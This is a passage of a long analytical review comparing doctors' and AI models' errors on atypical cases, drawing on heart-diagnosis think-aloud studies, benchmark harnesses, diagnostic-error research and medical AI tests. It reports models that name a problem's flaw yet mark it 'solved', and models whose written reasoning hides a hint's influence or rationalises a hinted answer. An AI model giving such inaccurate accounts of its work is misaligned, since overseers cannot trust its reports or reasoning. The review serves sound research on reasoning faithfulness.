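ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra with different amounts of reasoning. On the standard setup, where the model could keep only its notes from earlier moves, it scored 35.2% with reasoning set to "none", 17.5% on "low", 38.6% on "medium" and 62.7% on "max". On the adapted setup, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. More reasoning generally helped on the standard setup, but what the model could carry over from earlier moves affected its score far more.

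GPT-5.6 Sol is another example. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, it scored 7.8% on the official setup because that setup discarded its reasoning after every action. When OpenAI kept the reasoning, it reported a score above Claude Opus 5's. A person who forgot their reasoning after each move would also struggle with these games. The human testers could remember theirs, so OpenAI's setup is closer to their conditions in this respect. ARC Prize still reports results from both setups because the official one treats all developers' models alike and because ARC Prize thinks a truly general system should manage with notes.

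The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* calls this surrounding software a "harness", the engineers' term. A harness can be brittle. In the foundation's early tests, one built by Duke University researchers raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another.

Researchers could easily test reasoning mode directly by giving the riddle pairs to the same models with reasoning on and off. They would check whether the models do better on the altered riddles without doing worse on the originals. Neither ARC-AGI-3 nor mARC can be used for this test, because ARC-AGI-3 has no trap cases and mARC has no controls.

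### Which people to compare with

The human score on a test also depends on how researchers combine people's answers. The ARC Prize Foundation says that people can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two people on a panel of about ten finished each one. While developing the games, it tested 486 members of the public, who were not selected for skill at puzzles, and rejected or revised games that too few could finish. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists the results for the 25 public games, which are easier than the private ones. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All ten people who played one game finished it, but only two of 14 finished another.

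The human baseline for efficiency is the median number of actions among people who completed each level, so it leaves out those who failed. The foundation originally used the second-best player, but changed this because one lucky run could distort the result. A critic objects in *momom2's shortform* that the baseline guarantees a high human score, and calls the headline comparison "basically p-hacking", meaning that the foundation chose its measure to get the result it wanted. This is too harsh a criticism of the test, since the foundation publishes its rule and wanted games that people can solve. But the objection is fair if someone reads "100%" as an ordinary person's score. On the previous test, ARC-AGI-2, the average person scored 66%, while the combined answers of five to ten people included a correct one for every question, according to Scientific American's *AI's Achilles Heel*.

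The 42% is probably too low as a measure of what people can do. Testers got only $5 for each game they finished and could move on whenever they liked. Among the failed attempts that ended within 20 minutes, half lasted less than five minutes.

The mARC results show how much the method of counting matters. These figures all follow from the same five physicians' answers:

| Way of counting | Physicians' score |
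|---|---|
| Average of the five | 66% |
| Questions that at least three got right | 80% |
| Questions that at least two got right | at least 96% |

Claude Opus 4.1, with 75%, beats the average physician but not the majority of the group. mARC would be almost completely solvable by humans under the foundation's rule for games, which counts a problem as solvable if two people solve it. Guessing inflates this result somewhat, because two out of five people will sometimes guess the right answer to a multiple-choice question. Pooling a model's answers over several runs might raise its score too.

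Whom to compare a model with depends on the question. A hospital deciding whether to rely on a model needs a comparison with doctors in the relevant specialty who have their usual time and access to colleagues. A panel is enough to find out whether a problem has a fair answer. Researchers studying whether a failure is specific to machines need people who have practiced the default response as much as the models have.

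For the riddles, the experts would be people who know the originals by heart. Chess experts who knew a familiar checkmate often missed a shorter one, so riddle enthusiasts might well say that the horse is called Friday even when the cowboy leaves on Monday. Fascendini and colleagues excluded eight answers from people who already knew the riddle, but eight would have been too few to test this.

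## What experts and models say as they go wrong

Two doctors can give the same wrong diagnosis for different reasons. One may have overlooked the decisive cue, while the other saw it and decided it didn't matter. They get the same score, but they probably need different help. To tell such errors apart, psychologists ask people to think aloud, saying whatever they are thinking as they work on a problem, and then study the transcripts. Language models leave a similar record when they write out their working.

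### Twelve people and four heart cases

Feltovich, Johnson and colleagues (1984), in *LCS*, had 12 people at the University of Minnesota think aloud while diagnosing four real cases of congenital heart disease. Four were medical students who had just finished a six-week course in pediatric cardiology and had looked after 25 to 30 such patients. Four were trainees who had seen about 150 patients each. The four experts were two senior fellows, who had seen about 400 patients each, and two faculty members, who had practiced for more than 20 years and seen perhaps 5,000 to 10,000 patients.

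Each person read a typed patient file aloud, one numbered finding at a time, and could look back but not skip ahead. The researchers asked for hunches after the medical history, the physical examination, the X-ray and the electrocardiogram (EKG), which records the heart's electrical activity. At the end, they asked for a diagnosis and up to two alternatives.

Cases 1 and 2 were garden-path cases, with strong early signs of the wrong disease, so that everyone would start by suspecting it. Whether they give it up depends on how precisely they know what that disease should look like. The researchers chose the files from hospital records and did not alter the findings to mislead anyone.

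The team also drew up a competitor set for each case before anyone attempted it. James Moller, its pediatric cardiologist, listed the diseases that doctors would most easily confuse with the right one, and the findings that would separate them. The team then checked his lists against a standard reference work and added some diseases but removed none. Earlier studies had counted how many diseases doctors considered and found no difference between experts and novices. With a competitor set, researchers can check whether people considered the right diseases, and because the set is written in advance, they can't adjust it to suit the results.

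### The missing click

The patient in Case 1 had aortic stenosis, a narrowing that obstructs blood leaving the left side of the heart. The narrowing is usually at the aortic valve, but it can also be just below the valve, as in this patient, or just above it. These three forms made up the competitor set.

Finding 17 was a vibration the doctor could feel on the patient's chest, a strong sign of the common form but compatible with the others. Finding 18, the decisive cue, was the absence of the click that a narrowed valve normally makes as it opens. Finding 22, an enlarged aorta on the X-ray, was evidence against a narrowing above the valve.

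Eight of the 12 people diagnosed the common form: all four students, two trainees and both fellows. The other two trainees and both faculty members were right. The transcripts show that the eight handled the missing click in three ways:

| What they made of the missing click | Who |
|---|---|
| Evidence for the common form | Two students |
| Did not connect it with the common form | One student, one trainee |
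| Evidence against the common form, but kept the diagnosis | One student, one trainee, both fellows |

The two people who missed the connection hadn't yet thought of aortic stenosis when they read about the click, and they didn't return to the click later.

Six of the eight never mentioned the right disease. In interviews afterward, all six could describe it, so they had the knowledge but didn't use it. Thinking of the disease was not always enough. One of the fellows compared all three forms against five findings and still chose the wrong one.

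For the student and the trainee who noticed the contrary evidence and kept their diagnosis, Feltovich and colleagues found a likely reason. Both seem to have believed that the enlarged aorta causes the click:

tight valve → enlarged aorta → click

According to the physiology the researchers relied on, the valve causes both directly:

tight valve → click

tight valve → enlarged aorta

If the click were only a sign of an enlarged aorta, an X-ray showing the aorta would make the click unnecessary. Both people worried about the missing click until they reached the X-ray. The student suggested that the missing click "may have been a subjective finding of the person examining", which is an example of a knowledge shield.

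The researchers found the same causal mistake stated, or at least strongly implied, in the introductory textbook these people used. Moller wrote the textbook and is apparently the same cardiologist who drew up the competitor sets. This explanation rests on two people's remarks, and the researchers don't offer a similar one for the two fellows.

The faculty members reached the right answer in different ways. One named all three forms as soon as the vibration came up. The other said the patient must have the common form "until proved otherwise", then dropped that diagnosis one finding later because there was no click. The strong default response did no harm because this doctor knew exactly what would rule it out.

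### The other three cases

| Right diagnoses | Students | Trainees | Fellows | Faculty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 (garden path) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Case 2 (garden path) | 0 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Case 3 (straightforward) | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Case 4 (several similar diseases) | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 | 1 of 2 |

The child in Case 2 had a defect in which all the veins from the lungs join the wrong side of the heart. The heart sounds suggested a much more common problem, a hole between the heart's upper chambers. But the child's skin was slightly blue, which counts against every disease in the competitor set except the right one. Four people, including both fellows, chose a partial version of the defect, in which only some of the veins join the wrong side, because the X-ray showed a classic sign of it. Both fellows had said that the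 blue skin was evidence against that diagnosis. One trainee considered the right answer but wrongly believed that no five-year-old could have it.

Feltovich and colleagues point out that textbooks sort heart defects by whether the patient is blue, which puts the partial and complete versions in different groups. This may be why people thought of the partial version and not the complete one. The faculty members seemed to group the two together, as diseases that send too much blood through the right side of the heart. One participant phoned the next day to say the answer had "dawned on him in the shower."

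Everyone diagnosed Case 3 correctly, although only one faculty member considered all five diseases in the competitor set. Students and faculty would have scored the same on a test made up of such cases.

In Case 4, a newborn had a blocked pulmonary valve. Three trainees instead diagnosed a blocked tricuspid valve, which fits a textbook rule about the direction of the heart's electrical activity. The baby's reading of +50 degrees technically satisfied the rule, but the experts who judged it said they would want a reading near zero or below for that diagnosis. One faculty member chose a third disease despite 20 years of practice.

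The groups are too small to show how often people at each level make such mistakes. For example, the two fellows did worse than the trainees on both garden-path cases, but that could easily be chance. The study also had only one straightforward case to compare with the others. It is more useful as evidence of how people with the relevant knowledge can miss or dismiss a decisive cue.

### Impossible problems reported as solved

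*Language Models Can Notice an Impossible Engineering Problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) reports a similar gap between noticing and acting in language models. Yang and Wang wrote 30 pairs of mechanics problems. One problem in each pair could be solved, and the other had one detail changed to make it impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could carry or a disk spinning faster than its bursting speed. Two independent calculation methods had to agree on every answer to within one part in a million.

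Each reply had to end with the status "solved" or "cannot solve", but the prompt did not warn the models that a problem might be flawed. Yang and Wang counted a reply as rejecting the problem if it said "cannot solve" or withheld an answer. Separately, AI raters judged whether each reply named the flaw, without being told which model had written the reply.

In one pair, a beam rests on a bed that can push up on it but can't pull it down. The loads lift the left end by 3.49 mm, but in the flawed version a gauge shows that end moving down by 2.84 mm. GPT-6 Astra pointed out the contradiction and answered "cannot solve". Claude Fable 5.1 also pointed it out but then ignored the gauge, calculated the rest and answered "solved". Claude Sonnet 5 took the gauge as confirmation that the end had stayed down.

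The table gives results for nine of the 14 models. Each column is out of 30 problems. A model counted as recognizing a flaw if it named the flaw, whatever status it gave.

| Model | Valid problems solved | Flawed problems rejected | Flaws recognized |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
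| Claude Opus 5 | 29 | 23 | 30 |
| GPT-5.5 | 18 | 28 | 26 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 25 | 7 | 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 16 | 3 | 5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5 failed to reject 12 of their 90 flawed problems. All 12 replies named the flaw, and in 11 of them the model solved a corrected version of the problem. An engineer who read the reply would see the correction, but a program that read only the status would miss it. Even a program that processed the whole structured answer would miss it in five of the 11 replies, which mentioned the correction only in the surrounding text.

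This is a less serious mistake than the wrong diagnoses in the heart study. Eight of the 12 replies concerned the beam and its gauge, and a real engineer might well decide that the gauge was faulty. The student who dismissed the missing click also trusted the diagnosis more than the contrary evidence, but was wrong about the patient. Some errors by the other models are closer to the student's. Opus 4.8 named the flaw in eight of the problems it failed to reject, and in five of these it still gave figures for a situation that couldn't exist. Sonnet 5 often ran a check that should have exposed the flaw, then drew the wrong conclusion from the result.

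The valid problems serve as controls. GPT-OSS-120B rejected 10 flawed problems, but it also rejected 14 valid ones, each time because it found the calculation too hard to do by hand. GPT-5.5 solved fewer valid problems than Opus 4.8 but rejected four times as many flawed ones, so being better at solving valid problems doesn't always mean being better at rejecting flawed ones.

### The effect of a warning

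On nine of the pairs, Yang and Wang also tried a prompt that told models to check for flaws and let them answer "flawed" instead of "cannot solve". Every model that had missed a flaw on these pairs rejected more of the flawed problems with this prompt. Five Claude models together rejected the flawed version in 44 of 45 cases, up from 18. But five of the 14 models also rejected more valid problems, and GPT-5.5 got both versions right on only four pairs, down from seven.

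The researchers then gave four Claude models all 30 pairs again. They compared the original prompt with one that offered "flawed" as a status and asked for the type of flaw and a reason, but did not tell the models to check for flaws.

| Model | Flawed problems rejected, original prompt | Flawed problems rejected, new status | Valid problems solved, original prompt | Valid problems solved, new status |
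|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 28 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 9 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 19 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 | 29 of 30 | 25 of 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 16 | 15 of 16 | 11 of 16 | 7 of 16 |

A usage limit cut Sonnet 5's run short, and six of its 16 attempts at flawed problems under the original prompt ended without a reply.

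The improvement suggests that models often fail to reject a problem because the answer format gives them no natural way to report a flaw they have noticed. But that can't be the whole explanation for Opus 4.8, because it had not named most of the flaws it missed in the first test. Asking for the type of flaw may also have prompted it to look for one.

Opus 5's results also varied a lot between runs. With the original prompt, it rejected 23, 26 and 29 flawed problems in its first three runs, then 12 in the retest about a day later. Yang and Wang can't tell whether the company had changed the model or its results simply vary this much.

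### What people leave out

These findings depend on what people said and models wrote, and neither is a complete record. *What You Find Depends on How You Measure It*, a study of physicians' diagnoses, points out that people can report only thoughts they are paying attention to. They may also change what they say because a researcher is listening.

The six people in Case 1 who never mentioned the right disease may still have thought of it. Feltovich and colleagues suggest that one faculty member silently considered other diseases before naming them. But they asked everyone for hunches four times and for alternatives at the end, so anyone who seriously considered the right disease would probably have mentioned it.

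Speaking can also change how people think. *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition* describes an analysis of 94 studies in which people did no better or worse on average when they only thought aloud, but did better when they had to explain their thinking. The effect may depend on the task. If the requests for hunches in the heart study had any effect, they probably helped, so they are unlikely to be why eight people got Case 1 wrong.

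Thinking aloud also seems to work on trick questions, which are closer to atypical cases. *Tell Us What You Really Think* used questions such as what place a runner is in after passing the person in second place. The answer is second, but many people say first. People who thought aloud did about as well as people who worked silently. Most of those who fell for the trick showed no sign of reconsidering, though some reconsidered and still got it wrong.

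Reports made during a task are generally more reliable than later ones, because people may misremember or alter what they thought, as *Cognitive processes of scientific problem-solving while using simulations* notes. This is less of a problem for the interviews in the heart study, which mainly tested what people knew. But asking about a disease also reminds people of it. In the interviews, the six could describe the right disease when asked, which is easier than thinking of it unprompted.

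### What models leave out

To test whether a model's written reasoning reflects what produced its answer, researchers often add a hint to a question, such as a remark that an expert favors option C. If the model switches to C, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that in a 2025 Anthropic study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Anthropic also found that reasoning that left out the hint was usually longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so the models weren't just being brief.

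Young tested 12 newer or comparable models with public weights and found rates from 39.7% to 89.9%. These figures depend partly on who judges the reasoning, since Young reports that three ways of classifying the same replies gave rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

A model may also mention something in its working but leave it out of its answer. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), models acknowledged the hint only in their working in 55.4% of the cases where it had influenced them, and didn't acknowledge it at all in 11.8%. The raters in the engineering study read only the models' final replies, so some models that seemed not to have noticed a flaw may have mentioned it in their working.

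Zaman and Srivastava, in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can leave out a hint and still be accurate in what it includes. For some models, more than half of the reasoning that hint tests had labeled unfaithful was faithful by other tests. The criticism is fair, and it applies to people too, since nobody can say everything that influenced them. But some written reasoning is misleading as well as incomplete. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that received a trigonometry problem with the hint that the answer was 4. The model worked backward from the hint to find an intermediate value that would give 4, but its written steps looked like an ordinary solution. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that even when nobody has planted a hint, models can justify answers that they reached for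 other reasons.

A model's written steps seem to affect its answer more when the task is harder for it. Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, took correct solutions by small models, put a mistake into one step, deleted the steps after it and had the model continue. With Gemma 2 9B, the mistake led to a wrong answer 3.9% of the time on school mathematics, 22.3% on MMLU and 40.9% on a set of harder reasoning tasks. The kind of mistake also differed between the sets, but further tests showed that difficulty mattered much more.

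*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers could often predict a model's final answer from its internal activity long before the text revealed it, especially on easy recall questions. But when a model wrote that it was changing its mind, its internal activity nearly always showed a large shift too.

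Garden-path cases look easy, so a model may settle on the default response early and then write reasoning that played little part in that choice. None of these studies tested this directly. If models do this, their written reasoning would be least informative about the failures researchers most want to explain.

What a person or model says is therefore better evidence than what they leave out, especially if something else confirms it. Yang and Wang could check the models' words against their numbers, and in most of the 12 replies the numbers matched the corrected problem the model said it was solving. Feltovich and colleagues had no such check on the student who stopped worrying about the click. They could have given some participants the same file without the X-ray. If the textbook's mistake was the reason, people who believed it should have been more willing to give up their diagnosis.

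## Unusual cases from medical practice

Doctors also see unusual cases that arise naturally, which medical researchers call atypical presentations. *Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors in Internal Medicine* (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2025) reviews 56 papers on how these presentations relate to wrong, late or missed diagnoses. Nearly all the papers report a link, but the strength of the evidence varies, and 14 of them only name atypical presentations as a contributing factor.

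### How researchers decide that a case is atypical

Only 34 of the 56 papers define or measure atypicality, and the definitions differ even for the same disease. Several research groups called a heart attack atypical if the patient had no chest pain. A Chinese group studied patients whose main symptom was throat discomfort. A Russian group called a heart attack atypical unless the patient had severe, prolonged pain that nitroglycerin didn't relieve. A patient with mild chest pain would therefore be typical by the first definition and atypical by the Russian one.

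What counts as atypical also changes as doctors learn more. Doctors considered loss of taste an atypical symptom of COVID-19 early in the pandemic but not later (Harada, Kawamura and colleagues, 2024, in their plan for the review, *Definitions and Measurements for Atypical Presentations at Risk for Diagnostic Errors*).

The reviewers sorted a patient's features into four kinds. Primary features are the ones textbooks always list, such as chest pain in a heart attack. Suggestive features are less central but still bring the disease to mind. Uncommon features are rare but known signs of the disease, and "chameleon" features are primary features of some other disease. All 29 of the definitions that the reviewers could classify this way describe patients without the primary features. Only one describes patients with chameleon features, such as those whose stroke causes only psychiatric symptoms.

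This research mostly covers patients who lack the usual signs of their disease. Tests like MedEinst and mARC mostly use another kind of atypical case, in which a prominent feature points to a wrong answer. Doctors and models could differ in how well they handle the two kinds.

### Diseases and patients that recur

The diseases doctors misdiagnose tend to be common ones. Of the 40 papers about particular diseases, 21 concern diseases of the blood vessels, mainly heart attacks and strokes, though that partly reflects what researchers chose to study. *Using voluntary reports from physicians to learn from diagnostic errors* (Okafor, Payne and colleagues, 2015) analyzed 214 errors in two American emergency departments. The conditions most often involved in the errors were sepsis (9.6%), heart attacks and related conditions (9.1%), fractures (8.6%) and injuries to blood vessels (8.6%).

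Older people and women are more likely to have a heart attack without chest pain. In an American registry of 434,877 patients, those without chest pain were 74 years old on average and 49% were women, compared with 67 years old and 38% among those with chest pain. Doctors were less likely to suspect a heart attack when admitting patients without chest pain.

Doctors can miss a disease when the patient is unusually young or old for it. *Diagnostic Errors in the ED* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2023) lists young people with strokes, older people with appendicitis, women, and non-White patients among those whose diagnoses emergency doctors tend to miss.

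### Shares of errors

Many of the papers report the share of errors that involved an atypical presentation. The figures range from 3% to 92%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

| Errors studied | Figure | What it is a percentage of |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in diagnosing endemic fungal infections | 3% | Contributing factors named in a survey of doctors |
| Errors found at autopsy in older patients | 17% | Errors, counting those caused by an atypical presentation |
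| Missed strokes in malpractice claims | 35.7% | Errors, counting those with only atypical symptoms |
| Missed strokes in emergency care | 79.3% | Missed patients, counting those with nontraditional symptoms |
| Delayed diagnoses of ectopic pregnancy | 92% | Delayed patients, counting those with unusual pain or none |

The reviewers report that 31.1% of the diagnostic errors in the study by Okafor and colleagues involved atypical presentations. This seems to be a misreading. In their abstract, Okafor and colleagues list 106 "non-remediable" factors that contributed to errors, and say that about 31% of these factors were atypical presentations. The reviewers' figure is probably a share of those factors, since 33 out of 106 is 31.1%. As a share of the 214 errors, 33 would be about 15%.

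That study also covered only a small selection of errors, because doctors reported them voluntarily. In *Voluntary Medical Incident Reporting Tool to Improve Physician Reporting of Medical Errors*, Okafor, Doshi and colleagues (2015) write that staff reported incidents of any kind for 0.07% of emergency visits in 2009 and 0.44% in 2012. *Two decades of diagnostic safety research* points out that physicians don't always know they have made an error. If they remember surprising cases better than ordinary ones, their reports will overrepresent atypical cases.

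### The missing denominator

Even an accurate figure for the share of misdiagnoses that are atypical cases would not show how often doctors get atypical cases wrong, because it leaves out the ones they got right. Suppose two hospitals each see 2,000 patients and misdiagnose 100, of whom 31 are atypical cases. The share is 31% at both, but if one hospital saw fewer atypical cases than the other, it got a larger fraction of them wrong.

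| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Atypical patients | 100 | 620 |
| Errors on atypical patients | 31 | 31 |
| Error rate on atypical patients | 31% | 5% |
| Typical patients | 1,900 | 1,380 |
| Errors on typical patients | 69 | 69 |
| Error rate on typical patients | 3.6% | 5% |

Both hospitals would report that 31% of their errors involved atypical presentations. Doctors at Hospital A are brittle, while those at Hospital B do equally well on both kinds of patient. To tell the hospitals apart, a researcher needs to know how common atypical patients are:

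error rate on atypical cases = (atypical share of errors × overall error rate) / atypical share of patients

For Hospital A this is (0.31 × 0.05) / 0.05, or 31%. For Hospital B it is (0.31 × 0.05) / 0.31, or 5%.

Hindsight is a second problem, because reviewers who know that a doctor missed a diagnosis may look harder for something unusual about the patient. Suppose reviewers at Hospital B relabel 20 of the misdiagnosed typical patients as atypical, but none of the correctly diagnosed ones. The error rate on atypical patients rises to 51 out of 640, or 8%, and the rate on typical patients falls to 49 out of 1,360, or 3.6%. The relabeling alone makes the doctors look worse at diagnosing atypical patients than typical ones.

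Hautz, Kämmer and colleagues (2019), in *Diagnostic error increases mortality and length of hospital stay*, criticize much of the research on diagnostic error for looking only at errors. They cite a Dutch study that also included correct diagnoses. Doctors had been too selective in reaching 26 of the 34 diagnoses that later changed (76%), but also in reaching 87 of the 213 that didn't (41%). Most of the diagnoses they reached this way, 87 of 113, therefore held up.

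### Studies with both numbers

A few studies of atypical presentations also include patients who were diagnosed correctly. Watanabe's group in Japan examined 321 patients admitted to hospital directly from a first outpatient visit, 39 of them after a diagnostic error. Reviewers judged 64.1% of the misdiagnosed patients atypical, compared with 29.4% of the others. Doctors had therefore misdiagnosed 25 of the 108 atypical patients (23%) and 14 of the 213 typical ones (7%). The study was retrospective, so hindsight may have widened the gap.

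Researchers can avoid that problem by grouping patients by their main symptom. Newman-Toker, Peterson and Badihian (2022), in *Diagnostic Errors in the Emergency Department*, reviewed 279 studies for a US government agency. According to Patient Safety Solutions, they found that emergency doctors missed 17% of strokes overall, but 40% when the main symptom was dizziness and only 4% when it was weakness. This is good evidence of a large drop in accuracy on atypical cases, because identifying a symptom like dizziness takes much less judgment than deciding whether a case is atypical. The higher miss rate doesn't show that the doctors reasoned badly. Most dizzy patients haven't had a stroke, and treating them all as if they had would catch more strokes but lead to many needless tests.

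In a 2025 simulation study with 27 participants, 35% of physicians misdiagnosed a mild, atypical stroke, while none misdiagnosed a typical one.

To avoid hindsight, Hautz and colleagues asked emergency doctors at a Swiss hospital to rate patients at admission. The doctors rated how typical each of 755 patients admitted to internal medicine wards was for the diagnosis they had just made. By discharge, the main diagnosis had changed substantially for 12.3% of patients, and the odds of a change were about three times as high when the doctor had rated the patient atypical. For example, if the diagnosis changed for 10% of the other patients, it would have changed for about 25% of the atypical ones.

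The estimate is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.33 to 6.96 times the odds. Questionnaires were missing for 250 patients, and a different method of filling in the missing data reduced the estimate to 2.2. The ratings also predicted changes in diagnosis poorly. Given one patient whose diagnosis would change and one whose wouldn't, a statistical model that used the ratings could tell which was which only 58% of the time.

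More importantly, the doctors rated how well the patient fit the diagnosis they had chosen, which might be wrong. A patient with a blood clot in the lung may look atypical to a doctor who has wrongly diagnosed pneumonia. The ratings therefore show that doctors sometimes notice a poor fit and keep the diagnosis anyway, as some people did in the heart study. Doctors probably wouldn't rate the patient as atypical in the most deceptive garden-path cases, in which the patient fits the wrong diagnosis very well.

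A second Swiss study, *Diagnostic Discrepancies Between Emergency Department Assessment and Internal Medicine Discharge Diagnosis* (Ackfeld, Guechi and colleagues, 2026), could not test this result. The researchers followed 515 patients at another hospital, and the diagnosis changed for 52 of them (10.1%). With so few changed diagnoses, the data gave no usable estimate for atypical presentation, so the researchers had to leave it out of their statistical model. The diagnosis was more likely to change when doctors had rated a case as difficult, though this result depended on how the researchers analyzed the ratings. The 515 patients were only about an eighth of those admitted, and the researchers couldn't tell how the others differed.

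### ClinEdge's 32 hard cases

There is less evidence about AI systems in medical practice. Harada (2023) reported that an older AI symptom checker, used in real clinics for three years, was less accurate for atypical presentations. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (*ClinEdge*, October 2026) tested newer systems on 32 real patient cases, most involving bones and joints. Each case had at least one feature that the clinicians expected to make pattern matching fail, such as a fracture that is easy to overlook, a misleading history or anatomy that rules out the usual operation. All but one case included an image, usually an X-ray.

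The researchers gave each case once to seven systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. They used the public versions at the highest reasoning settings. An orthopedic surgeon graded all the answers against what had happened to the patient, and a panel of 19 physicians reviewed the grades. On multiple-choice questions, a system passed only if it chose the right option and gave sound reasoning for it.

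Of the 224 answers, 47 passed, or 21%. The total includes four runs by the search engine Perplexity that never finished, and without them the rate is 21.4%. The best systems, Microsoft Copilot and Sarvam 105B, passed eight cases each and the worst passed five, a difference that could easily be due to chance. There were 11 cases that all seven systems failed and only one that all seven passed.

### What went wrong

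Sharma and colleagues sort the failures into 18 types in five groups. The first group covers errors in reading images. Systems often found one abnormality and stopped looking. For example, only two systems found both fractures in a 25-year-old man who had broken his thighbone and kneecap in a road accident.

The second group concerns diagnosis and treatment. A 73-year-old woman with a three-year-old knee replacement had pain and swelling after a fall. All seven systems failed her case. Most diagnosed a fracture near the implant but disagreed about which bone was broken. Two recommended replacing the artificial knee, which the graders considered completely unnecessary. In another case, six of the seven chose surgery for a patient who didn't need it.

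In the third group, systems gave the patient's history too much or too little weight. In one case, the researchers wrote a history that contradicted the image. All seven systems picked the right option, but three failed because they misread the image. The only case without an image described alarming symptoms and gave a harmless explanation for them, but six systems still recommended tests for a serious disease. These six were too cautious, like the models that answered "drive" when there was no need.

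The fourth group is inconsistency. Systems sometimes gave different answers to the same case on different dates. None of the failing answers included a statement of doubt or a request for a better image.

The fifth group concerns the format of the question. Six of the patients appeared twice, once with answer options and once without. That gave 42 pairs of verdicts, and the two verdicts differed in 16 of those pairs.

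| Case | Systems that passed with options | Systems that passed without options | Verdicts that differed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worn spine in the neck | 1 of 7 | 7 of 7 | 6 |
| Pelvic injury | 1 of 7 | 1 of 7 | 2 |
| Failed knee repair | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 2 |
| Hip fracture with another illness | 2 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 2 |
| Several leg injuries | 4 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 4 |
| Deformity on both sides in a child | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 | 0 |

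Sharma and colleagues plausibly suggest that a system answering without options can pass by mentioning every reasonable treatment, while one given options can get help from the list. But a rate of changed verdicts clearly above zero doesn't establish that the format effect is real, as the researchers conclude it does. Some verdicts would differ even if a system answered the same question twice in the same format, and single runs can't show how many. The two formats also had different grading rules. Six of the 16 changes came from one patient, and at least one pair includes a Perplexity run that never finished.

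### Failing together

Most of the systems chose the same wrong option on 9 of the 11 multiple-choice questions. Sharma and colleagues conclude that asking a second company's system gives little protection and suggest that the systems share a weakness because they learned from similar data.

The first conclusion is reasonable for cases like these, but the evidence for a shared cause is weaker. Pairs of systems agreed on 74.4% of verdicts, compared with the 66.8% expected if their failures were independent. The expected figure is calculated as if all the cases were equally hard. If half of them were too hard for any system and each system independently passed 42% of the rest, the pass rate would still be 21%, but pairs would agree about 76% of the time.

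Choosing the same wrong option is stronger evidence, but the researchers had taken several of the wrong options from answers that systems gave without a list, which made it more likely that several systems would choose the same one. People also give the same wrong answers without sharing training data in the way models do. In the heart study, eight of 12 people made the same wrong diagnosis in the first case.

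### How far the results go

ClinEdge has no typical cases, so it can't show that the systems do worse on atypical ones. They might be bad at reading X-rays in general. Sharma and colleagues cite studies in which similar systems were much worse than clinicians at finding fractures, which makes this more likely. Replacing each image with a radiologist's written description would help separate errors in reading the image from errors in reasoning.

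No physicians took the test either. The researchers say that a surgical trainee should be able to handle such material, but they haven't tested this, and the physicians who took mARC averaged only 66%. The treatment a patient received may also not have been the only acceptable one. The surgeon who graded the answers had also chosen the cases and written the questions, and most of the reviewing panel were orthopedic specialists too. Surgeons elsewhere might accept some of the plans that were graded as failing.

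One of the authors, Aditya Sharma, works for FutrBridge, whose address is listed as the paper's contact. The authors invite AI companies to test their models on the 28 unpublished cases and disclose that they may offer this as a service. They report no funding from the companies whose models they tested, and keeping the cases private prevents models from memorizing them. Still, a test that every system fails is easier to sell, and outsiders can fully check only the four published cases.

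### Doctors and AI systems compared

Studies of doctors at work can estimate how often errors happen, because some follow patients who arrive in the ordinary way. They are much less useful for finding the causes, since researchers rarely know what a doctor noticed or considered. ClinEdge is better suited to studying causes, because every system was given the same cases and the researchers could read the explanation behind each answer. But they picked the cases for their difficulty, and they acknowledge that the 79% failure rate is therefore not an everyday error rate.

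Comparing ClinEdge's 79% with the 10% or 12% of diagnoses that changed in the Swiss hospitals therefore does not show that doctors are far more reliable. The Swiss figures cover all kinds of patients and count only errors discovered before discharge. The closest figure for doctors is the 40% of strokes they miss in dizzy patients, but stroke is a different disease, and diagnosing it seldom depends on reading a bone X-ray.

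To compare doctors and AI systems fairly, researchers would give both the same information about a series of ordinary patients and record their diagnoses before anyone knew the outcome. Once the final diagnosis was clear, other doctors would rate how typical each patient had been for that disease, without seeing who had diagnosed it correctly. Researchers could then calculate the doctors' and AI systems' error rates on typical and atypical patients. They would need many patients, because only 52 of the 515 in the second Swiss study had a changed diagnosis, and fewer still would be atypical.

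## Which causes people and models share

A doctor and an AI model could both miss a stroke in a dizzy patient, the doctor because the department was busy and the model because its training data described few such patients. A quieter department would help the doctor, while the model would need more data. Researchers can't tell these causes apart from error rates alone, even when doctors and models see the same patients. The causes are easier to study in models, because researchers can control what a model learns from but not which patients a doctor sees over a career.

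### How training leaves an exception unlearned

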